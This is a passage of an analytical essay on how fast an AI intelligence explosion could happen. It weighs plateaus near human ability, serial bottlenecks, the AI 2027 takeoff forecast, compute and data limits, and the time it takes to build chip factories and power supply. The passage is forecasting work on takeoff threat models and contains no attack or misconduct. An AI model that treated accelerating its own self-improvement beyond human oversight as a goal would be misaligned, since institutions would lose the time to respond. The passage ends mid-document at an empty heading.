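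In a sense every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, so the question is whether the gains run out at our level. Yudkowsky finds it very hard to believe that a species as young as ours has crossed every important threshold. He names some we haven't crossed, such as rewriting our own mental code, spreading onto new hardware, and following very long chains of reasoning without error. I see no good reason in the objection to expect the gains to end with us, but it does weaken any forecast that simply extends the step from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky himself says that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

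### Would AI level off near human ability?

An AI might get stuck near the human level for a while even if much higher levels are possible. Ord lists several ceilings that it could reach long before the limits of intelligence. Silicon chips may have a lower limit than other hardware, and neural networks may have a lower limit than other algorithms. The available training data leaves out much of what people know but never put into words. The first self-improving AI might also have some flaw that stops its improvement early.

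The best reason to expect a plateau near human ability, rather than at some other level, is that models learn from data people produce. There is no obvious reason for a model that learns by predicting what people write to become much more capable than the writers. If people also have to grade its work, they may be unable to tell an excellent answer from one that only looks excellent.

However, many of the limits on human intelligence don't apply to AI. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a brain has to run on the energy a body can supply, and natural selection rewarded offspring rather than scientific discoveries. Eth and Davidson add that humans are presumably just the first life on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent life possible. It would be a coincidence if a machine with such different constraints levelled off at the human level.

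Chess programs kept improving after they had beaten the world champion, but a chess game always has a clear result. Computers can also check whether code passes a test or a proof is valid, so AI should be able to improve far beyond the human level in these areas. A plateau near that level is more plausible for work that only people can judge. AI research involves both kinds of work. Anyone can compare the numbers from a training run, but choosing which of a thousand possible experiments should get the chips takes judgement, and the right choice may become clear only much later.

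Even a temporary plateau could prevent a hard takeoff. If AI stayed slightly above human level for three years while researchers looked for a new method, institutions would have that time to respond, however high the next curve went. The length of the plateau would depend partly on whether progress required a new idea, which millions of AI researchers might find quickly, or something else, such as real-world data.

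### What has to happen in order

Even if every S-curve has a successor, the series may contain serial bottlenecks. Yudkowsky uses the term "serial causal depth" for the number of steps that happen one after another.

The order of discoveries sets a minimum number of steps, though, and a faster mind could take those steps in fewer years. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does in about a second takes at most a hundred steps in sequence, even if billions of neurons take part in each. Yudkowsky calculates that an ordinary processor of 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ steps in sequence in one day. A conversation that had run without a break for the past 150,000 years, with a new remark every five seconds, would have reached only about 10¹² remarks.

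A single arithmetical step is far simpler than a remark, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the computer's advantage. Even so, a takeoff that looked sudden from outside could contain a long series of attempts, most of them failures, in which the AI used what it learned from each attempt in the next and still climbed the S-curves, but quickly.

However, climbing each S-curve takes both thinking and waiting for instruments and experiments. A simple calculation shows how much the waiting matters.

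### Twenty years in two

Suppose that the route to vastly superhuman AI has ten stages, each of which would take human researchers two years. The stages must be done in order, so people would need twenty years. Now suppose that AI does 90 per cent of the work in each stage a hundred times as fast, but can't speed up the other 10 per cent. Each stage then takes 0.2 years for the part that AI can't speed up and 0.018 years for the rest, so all ten take about 2.2 years.

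In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the total time is

T = T₀ × (1 − p + p/s)

where T₀ is the time people would need. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole program.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
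| 90 per cent | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 99 per cent | 2.2 years | 5 months | 2.6 months |
| 99.9 per cent | 2 years | 2.6 months | 15 days |

Thinking faster soon stops helping unless the waiting also shrinks. If 10 per cent of the time needed for twenty years of progress is waiting, an AI that thinks infinitely fast would still need two years. The same progress could fit into six months only if waiting made up at most 2.5 per cent of the original time, and into two weeks only if it made up at most about 0.2 per cent.

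A single stage that doesn't shrink lengthens the total even more. If nine stages shrink as before but one still takes its full two years, the total is about four years instead of 2.2. This is the best version of the argument from S-curves, because a sceptic can rule out a hard takeoff by showing that just one unavoidable stage is slow.

However, the sum above may overestimate the time needed, because an AI might be able to avoid more of the waiting. Human researchers chose their route partly because of what people are good at, and an AI might find one that relies less on slow experiments. It could also start the slow parts of several stages at once, or run a hundred versions of an experiment together instead of one after another. Some of the waiting may already be over when a takeoff begins, if companies have built the necessary data centres for other reasons. But the sum would underestimate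 the time if the route had thirty stages instead of ten, and nobody knows the real number.

A fast takeoff that lasts a year or a few years has much weaker requirements. Even if 10 per cent of the process were waiting and one stage could not be sped up at all, the process would still shrink from twenty years to four.

### A century of research in a year

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is the best-known attempt to put real numbers into a sum like this. It accompanies *AI 2027*, which Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They estimate how long people alone would need to get from there to superintelligence,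 which they define as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and then how much AI would speed up the work at each stage. They assume throughout that nobody increases the computing power used for training.

| Stage | Time for people alone (median) | 80 per cent range | Speed-up from AI, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 to 25 |
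| To an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 |

They also give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the first stage takes no time.

We can roughly reproduce Kokotajlo and Lifland's result by hand. If the speed-up rises by a steady proportion as each stage progresses, the three stages take about 5, 3.5 and 2 months, so 118 years of human research are done in about ten months. Their simulation, which draws from the whole range of estimates, gives a median of about a year. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in their scenario, superintelligence follows in April 2028.

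The median forecast of a one-year takeoff falls just outside the definition of a hard takeoff, but the 80 per cent range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. That range includes both a hard takeoff of three months and a slow one of more than seventy years, so quoting only the median makes the forecast sound far more precise than it is.

The result depends mainly on whether AI can make research hundreds of times as fast, or only tens. The figure of 2,000 hardly matters, because if the speed-up never rose above 250, the hand calculation would still give about 13 months instead of ten. If it never rose above 25, the takeoff would last about five years, and if it stayed at 5, nearly twenty-four years.

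Kokotajlo and Lifland do account for waiting. They suppose that a superhuman coder would write code about a hundred times as fast as people do now but speed up research as a whole only fivefold, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try next. The later speed-ups are harder to justify because they depend on AI choosing experiments so well that it needs far fewer of them. For the 25-fold speed-up, they relied most heavily on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

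Sceptics expect much lower speed-ups. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes their view that takeoff would take decades, as AI becomes a little more intelligent, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the proceeds to become a little more intelligent again. Others reply that smarter researchers can get more out of the chips they already have, but the sceptics answer that finding out how takes experiments, which also need chips. Even some forecasters who accepted the basic set-up were more cautious. For the first stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was 0.3 years, while an aggregate of four forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting group, was 0.55 years.

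The estimates for people alone are even less certain. For the last stage they range from 2.4 years to a million years, which in effect means that nobody knows. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. Lifland told AXRP that they did this forecast fairly late, and that it influenced the spacing of some milestones in the scenario but mostly explained what they already thought. The scenario and the forecast are therefore not independent evidence.

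The team has since replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the team now expects AI to speed up research less before then. This changes when a takeoff would start more than how long it would last. A takeoff that begins in 2031 could still be over in a year. But the reason for the delay is also relevant to how long a takeoff would last, because the old forecast depended heavily on the same kind of speed-up.

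### Can the rounds keep getting shorter?

A speed-up of several hundred also poses a problem because AI improves in rounds, which a smooth model can hide. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI, one step might take months.

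In the simplest models of an explosion, the steps shrink without limit. In the Moore's Law series that Yudkowsky described, chip speed doubles in 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, published a similar model in 1985, in which the first doubling took two years and the whole series took four.

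Both series assume that everything speeds up, including manufacturing. If building and testing instead take one month of every doubling, and no amount of thinking can shorten that month, the first four doublings take 18, 9.5, 5.25 and 3.1 months, and later ones approach one month without reaching it. Speed no longer becomes infinite after 36 months. But ten doublings still take only 44 months, compared with 180 at the original pace, and after that chips double in speed about once a month.

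Ord proves a general version of this result. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round, and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. AI's capability, A, goes to infinity by a finite date if and only if

- the sum of all the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite, and
- the sum of all the improvements, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, is infinite.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements can't make an infinite total. If the improvements add up to something finite, A stays below a finite limit even after infinitely many rounds, as in the example of the halving gains.

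Generation time therefore has to approach zero quickly. If the first round takes a year and the nth takes 1/n years, a hundred rounds take just over five years, and the total grows without limit as more rounds are added. If the nth round instead takes 1/n² years, infinitely many rounds fit into less than twenty months. No improvement per round, however large, can make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

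This theorem rules out a mathematical singularity in most realistic cases, but it barely reduces the practical danger, because a hard takeoff doesn't require infinite growth. Growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching a vertical asymptote. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times as high as at the start.

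Ord expects AI growth to go through several phases. At first AI grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, each generation takes less time and growth speeds up. Then the generation time reaches a floor, and growth becomes exponential again but much faster than before. Finally AI approaches some ceiling, so the whole rise forms one large S-curve. He thinks a floor on generation time is likely because every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time.

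### How long a training run takes

The minimum time for each loop depends on the kind of improvement driving it. Ord's examples range from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to months, for designing better pretraining, to decades, for developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. A takeoff in hours would need very short loops, but Ord doubts that an AI could keep improving for long just by rewriting the software around a model that stayed the same.

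Changing the model usually requires training a new one. Eth and Davidson reported in 2025 that pretraining the most powerful systems took several months of continuous work in large data centres. Five such runs in sequence, at three months each, would take fifteen months even if AI did all the research between them instantly.

This is hard to reconcile with the later stages of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. At a speed-up of 250, AI would do about forty years of human research during a single two-month training run. The AIs doing the research couldn't benefit from most of it until the run ended, unless they had a quicker way to upgrade. A speed-up that high would be hard to sustain if training runs stayed close to their present length.

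But companies choose how long a training run lasts by weighing the value of finishing sooner against the cost of computing power. In a takeoff, a model could be out of date before its training finished, so they would have good reason to choose shorter runs. Better algorithms would also help shorten runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the developer uses part of the gain to cut the run to a third of its length and the rest to train a system with ten times the effective computing power. A two-month run would then take 20 days. If the developer could repeat this twice more, the next runs would take about 7 days and then 2, and all four would take about three months in total.

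That would be fast enough for a hard takeoff, but training would have to become 27,000 times as efficient in total, with a thirtyfold gain ready before each new run. A developer who cared only about speed could use the first thirtyfold gain to cut a run to two days, but the new model would be no larger than the last. Short rounds trade off against big improvements, and people who argue for a very fast takeoff sometimes assume both.

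AI might also improve without a new pretraining run. Eth and Davidson mention better prompting, shorter fine-tuning, direct changes to parts of an existing model, and a shift to a new kind of AI that needs little training. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. This seems right for an explosion over a year or two, but delay is a bigger problem for predictions of one within weeks.

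A takeoff within hours or days is therefore the hardest to defend. It would need either an enormous jump from a single round or a long series of improvements with almost no retraining, and Ord's doubts about the shortest loops apply to the second possibility. A takeoff over several months is possible if almost none of the work consists of waiting and either a handful of rounds is enough or training runs shrink to weeks. A takeoff over one to five years could happen despite nearly every obstacle considered so far, including two-month training runs and a stage that AI can't speed up at all.

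Faster research could also be dangerous without an explosion. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, and the pace never rose again, the world would get a decade of progress every year. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If those times began to fall from months to weeks, that would be an early sign that one of the faster takeoffs had become possible.

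## Would a fixed supply of compute or data stall the loop?

Every round of improvement takes compute as well as thinking. AI companies need chips to train the final model, to run the experiments that show which changes work, and to run the AI systems that do a growing share of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had risen 100-fold in six months.

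In a software intelligence explosion, a growing number of increasingly clever AI researchers have to run on the same fixed stock of chips as the experiments that test their ideas. A sceptic can grant that they would design excellent experiments and still expect progress to slow, because once every experiment is as good as it can be, new ideas keep getting harder to find and each one takes more experiments.

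### A hundred times the thinking

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute, or how easily one can replace the other. Formally, if pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the elasticity σ is the percentage by which a company that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per worker. The standard formula, with equal weights, is

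Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the speed of research, K is compute and L is thinking. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

Start with K and L both at 1, so that research goes at its normal speed, then raise L to 100 and leave K alone. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and

Y = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98

Research doesn't quite double in speed. Even infinite thinking would only remove the last term and bring Y to 2. If σ is 2, ρ is ½ and

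Y = (½ + ½ × 10)² = 30.25

with no ceiling at all.

The last column of the table shows how long a takeoff would last at each of these speeds, assuming ten doublings of AI efficiency that would each take human researchers six months. It leaves out the growing difficulty of research and any further growth in thinking.

| Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the thinking | Highest possible speed | Time for ten doublings |
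|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 30 months |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 | 18 months |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 | 10 months |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 6 months |
| 2 | 30 | no limit | 2 months |

An elasticity of 0.5 rules out a hard takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, however clever the AI researchers are. A takeoff over a few years is still possible if research doesn't get much harder.

Estimates of how easily labour can substitute for physical capital in other industries are mostly low. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reports that economists' estimates imply top speeds of 2 to 100 times the normal pace. One estimate for American manufacturing, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, implies a top speed of about 6 times the normal pace.

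Davidson doubts that these figures carry over to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, and they don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. He finds it implausible that the maximum speedup is below a factor of 10, and thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, the exact value hardly matters at first, because a hundredfold increase in thinking makes research 6 to 10 times faster. It matters a great deal later, when a millionfold increase would make research 24 times faster at the bottom of the range and 1,000 times faster at the top.

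He puts the chance of a very large software explosion, in which a year of software improvements has the same effect as 100,000 times as much training compute, at 10 to 40 per cent. This range is a guess based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. His warning about stretching the formula far beyond the data applies to it too.

### What AI companies spent

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from AI companies' spending. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute is a good substitute for people, companies should have used much more of it per employee. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when labour became twice as expensive relative to compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee.

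But the companies may have bought the compute because they had to. The largest models grew enormously over the decade, and a test on a tiny model may be of little use in predicting how a new method will work on a huge one. The other version of the analysis therefore counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that researchers could not replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without more of these large experiments.

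An elasticity of 2.58 would permit a takeoff of weeks or months. An elasticity near zero would prevent a software intelligence explosion, so AI progress could speed up only as fast as companies installed chips.

The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimate at the start of this section, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's compute and final training runs took 10 per cent, implies a ratio 27 times as high, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed, the version with large experiments "could be badly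 wrong", because that version in effect assumes that the number of such experiments never varied.

The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but research speed has a ceiling only when the elasticity is below 1. With equal weights, that ceiling would still be more than 300 times the normal speed, so it would hardly hinder a hard takeoff.

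A fixed supply of compute can prevent an explosion even when there is no ceiling. If the elasticity is exactly 1, research accelerates only if r, the returns to research, multiplied by the weight of thinking in the formula, exceeds 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the weight of compute at about two-thirds, which leaves a third for thinking. r would then have to exceed 3, which is close to the top of the range that Eth and Davidson consider likely and above the post's own estimate. A hundredfold increase in thinking would still make research 4.6 times as fast, so the world could get several years of progress in one, but the pace would then slow unless companies added chips.

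A company could learn much more by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the easier substitute of asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Fifteen per cent per point

That paper, by nine economists, does not assume a particular formula for research, because nobody knows much about how very capable AI would use compute. Its question is how much each gain in capability has to speed up research for the loop to accelerate without more people or chips.

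The economists measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general score for models. A gain of about 15 per cent in algorithmic efficiency adds one point. Efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that 15 per cent more research effort yields 15 per cent more efficiency in the long run. Each point therefore has to add at least 15 per cent to research effort, or the next gain will be smaller than the last.

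The actual figure seems to be lower. Models have gained 16 points since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which comes to about 9 per cent per point, and the economists think even that is very likely too high. They add that the benefit of each point has been growing, so the loop could pass the threshold soon.

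Passing it once would not guarantee a long acceleration, because shortages can weaken the loop again. Suppose training depends on two procedures that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that procedure's compute use to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. The economists therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at improving, and then the rest limits further progress. A spurt of a few months could be alarming, but it would count as a hard takeoff only if AI improved enormously during it.

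### Methods that work best at large scale

A fixed stock of chips may also limit which algorithms are useful. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

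The major exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of several hundredfold. Measured in doublings, the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between bigger models and more data account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

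A couple of discoveries that became more valuable as companies bought more chips account for much of what looked like a steady stream of new algorithms. Their value would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. James Tillman estimates in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with training runs held at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the switch to the transformer.

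Halving the rate of progress halves r, so Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 would become 0.5 to 2. Davidson admits in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.

Such methods are also hard to discover without large experiments. A method that works well only in a huge training run looks mediocre in a small one, so an AI with many ideas but few chips might discard it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

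This evidence has limits. The largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues tested had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 extrapolate a trend across several orders of magnitude. They also did not study the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models, and Tillman considers it deeply uncertain how much the gains from it depend on scale.

Researchers may also have found methods that suit large training runs because their companies kept buying chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that an AI with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make the most of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Tillman points out that each new level of compute may reveal methods that nobody could have noticed with less. If he is right, a hard takeoff could still happen, but perhaps only after companies build much larger data centres.

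### Getting more out of each experiment

AI researchers who are short of chips could use less chip time per experiment by speeding up the code and stopping experiments that are clearly failing. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Some of these savings soon run out, since code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

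Running more small experiments helps only if they predict the results of large ones. In his compute note for Forethought, Davidson observes that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest runs, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker if most of the measured progress came from scale, because growing training runs could have hidden a shortage of new discoveries.

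Gundlach and colleagues, however, have shown how small experiments might work. They tested tiny models of several sizes, and the trends showed that the transformer's advantage grew with size. An AI could test its own ideas the same way, though unlike the researchers, it would not know in advance which one would win.

AI could also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. It sets eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data, and allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The person or model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 does the programming and runs the experiments for everyone. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. A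 model that needs 20 hours of chip time to match a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Choosing better experiments raises the limit on how fast research can go. At an elasticity of 0.5, research could go at most twice as fast. If AI gets 2.3 times as much out of every hour of compute, the limit rises to 4.6, which is still too low for a hard takeoff in the simple calculation above. Another year of doubling every three months would bring the multiplier to 37 and the limit to 74, making a hard takeoff possible even at that low elasticity.

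All of this assumes that the result carries over to research at the leading companies, which is doubtful. The test problems fit on one chip and come with quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. The models' final scores, regardless of the compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Much of the recent gain therefore consists of reaching a good answer sooner.

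None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a really new component. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this isn't evidence that people are more inventive. But it means we can't tell from this test whether AI would find something like the transformer. A few discoveries of that kind seem to have mattered more than all the small improvements together.

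There is also a little direct evidence on whether thinking can replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments, and its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 while the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The uncertainty interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but gained little more after spending the first few thousand dollars.

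Jaffe and Sherburn also add their result to the economists' condition for acceleration. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop sustains itself over most of the range of values the economists consider plausible. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, but the results suggest that acceleration on fixed compute is much more likely after AI has taken over the whole research process than while people still do a substantial part of it.

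### Would the data run out?

Data could run short as well as chips. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common expectation that AI will surpass humans at everything soon after it takes over AI research. Reed's reason is the data such an AI would need.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports Reed's argument that AI research involves many skills people learn from experience, such as running enormous computer clusters and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of the data for teaching AI these skills does not exist. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI companies would need months of recordings to begin with, and the first attempt would probably fail. Reed expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for reinforcement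 learning, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts also holds back this work.

Replying in his Forethought piece on data, Davidson distinguishes quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity worries him least, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment, and because software improves partly by learning as much from less data.

Data quality is a harder problem. Companies can now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations, but once AI has overtaken the experts, it has to produce better examples itself. It could do this by thinking about a problem for a long time, or by setting tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find.

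Training data is scarce whenever an AI invents something new. Models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it, but no comparable material would exist for a method that an AI had just invented. The AI would have to write that material itself or learn from less of it.

Davidson thinks these problems would slow every step by roughly the same proportion, so each step would still take less time than the one before. He would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion. Eth and Davidson's accelerating series of doublings, which took eight months, would take twelve months if every step took 50 per cent longer and sixteen if every step took twice as long. A delay of that size could turn a hard takeoff into one that lasts a year or more.

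The conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. Each step in that series takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the handicap grew by more than a third with every step, because good examples became harder to make and check, each step would take longer than the last and the acceleration would stop. Davidson gives plausible reasons for a constant handicap, but no measurements.

One recent study suggests that an AI that is good at machine learning could do much of the work on data itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the study, which compared public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which require no expertise outside machine learning. But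 the study doesn't address McIntyre's problem, which concerns the practice tasks that come after pretraining.

Data could be a greater obstacle outside AI research. An intelligence explosion inside a data centre might produce an AI that is brilliant at research and programming but has never seen how most other jobs are done. Davidson expects it to invent a way of learning at least as efficient as a human's. Learning methods tend to transfer between fields even when trained models do not. The program AlphaZero, for example, used the same method to learn chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly.

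The AI would still need examples of each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share data that gives them an advantage, but Davidson thinks competition would eventually push them to share it. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. In his view, a takeoff could be hard in AI research, mathematics and programming, and take a year or so longer to reach most other work. If Reed is right about the missing data, even the takeoff in AI research would take years.

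## How tightly do chips, energy and physics limit a takeoff?

An AI could write some of its own training data, but more computing power requires chip factories and power stations. These take years to build, and physics limits how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy.

Construction times mainly affect how long a takeoff would take, while the physical limits of computing mostly determine how far it could go. If progress has to wait for a factory that takes three years to build, the takeoff can't be hard, whatever the factory makes possible afterwards. The physical limits, like the ceiling of any S-curve, matter only once growth gets close to them.

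### Better chips, and more of them

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. AI can improve the software that AI runs on, design better chips, or help produce more chips. The software loop can run in existing data centres, but the other two need factories to make new chips.

On paper, the loop through chip design looks very strong, since the returns to research, r, were probably far above 1 for chips. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman puts r at four to five, so each doubling of research labour makes chips 16 to 32 times as good. Human research labour took about ten years to double. AI could supply the same increase in weeks, but this would only produce designs, and someone would still have to make the chips.

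How long that takes depends on how much of the factory has to change. A new design for an existing production line needs no new building, but each batch of silicon wafers still spends months in the factory while machines build the chips layer by layer. Smaller transistors also need new production machines. Progress from shrinking transistors may be running out too. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, many forecasters think Moore's Law will end this decade, and most of the others think it already has.

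### Construction times

TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, is quicker to expand. TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity in 2024 and to double it again in 2025.

Power can take longer than either. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that getting a data centre running takes two to three years, while building a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. It also reported that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

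The agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world total, and expected 945 by 2030. Steady growth between those two figures would put them at about 545 in 2026. Rapid growth has a hard limit, because even if data centres took the output of every power station on Earth, they would have only about 67 times as much electricity as in 2024, or about six doublings.

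AI companies try to get around the delays by ordering years ahead. Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter.

### How much of the delay could intelligence remove?

Some of these delays are much less rigid than they look. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a data centre with 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. It used an empty factory instead of building a new one, and ran gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. So a good part of the usual two or three years is planning, permits and queues, and xAI avoided much of it without help from superhuman AI.

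An AI could probably speed up data centre construction by finding empty buildings near power lines, designing the cooling system in an afternoon and rearranging the schedule whenever a delivery was late. It could also get more usable chips from existing factories by reducing defects. But it couldn't make a town council meet sooner, and a new chip factory needs thousands of specialised machines that other factories have to build first.

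Even if AI cut the time needed to build a chip factory by 90 per cent, the three and a half years it took in Arizona would shrink only to a little over four months. The first wafers would then take several months to process, so new chips would start to arrive after seven or eight months, in small numbers. A hard takeoff would be over or nearly over by then. In a three-year takeoff, the same factory would produce chips for more than two years.

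Chips that companies have already ordered will keep arriving in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it grows 26 per cent in three months and just over sixfold in two years. Treating the stock of chips as fixed is therefore a good approximation for a hard takeoff but a poor one for a takeoff over several years.

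### What happens to software progress without new chips

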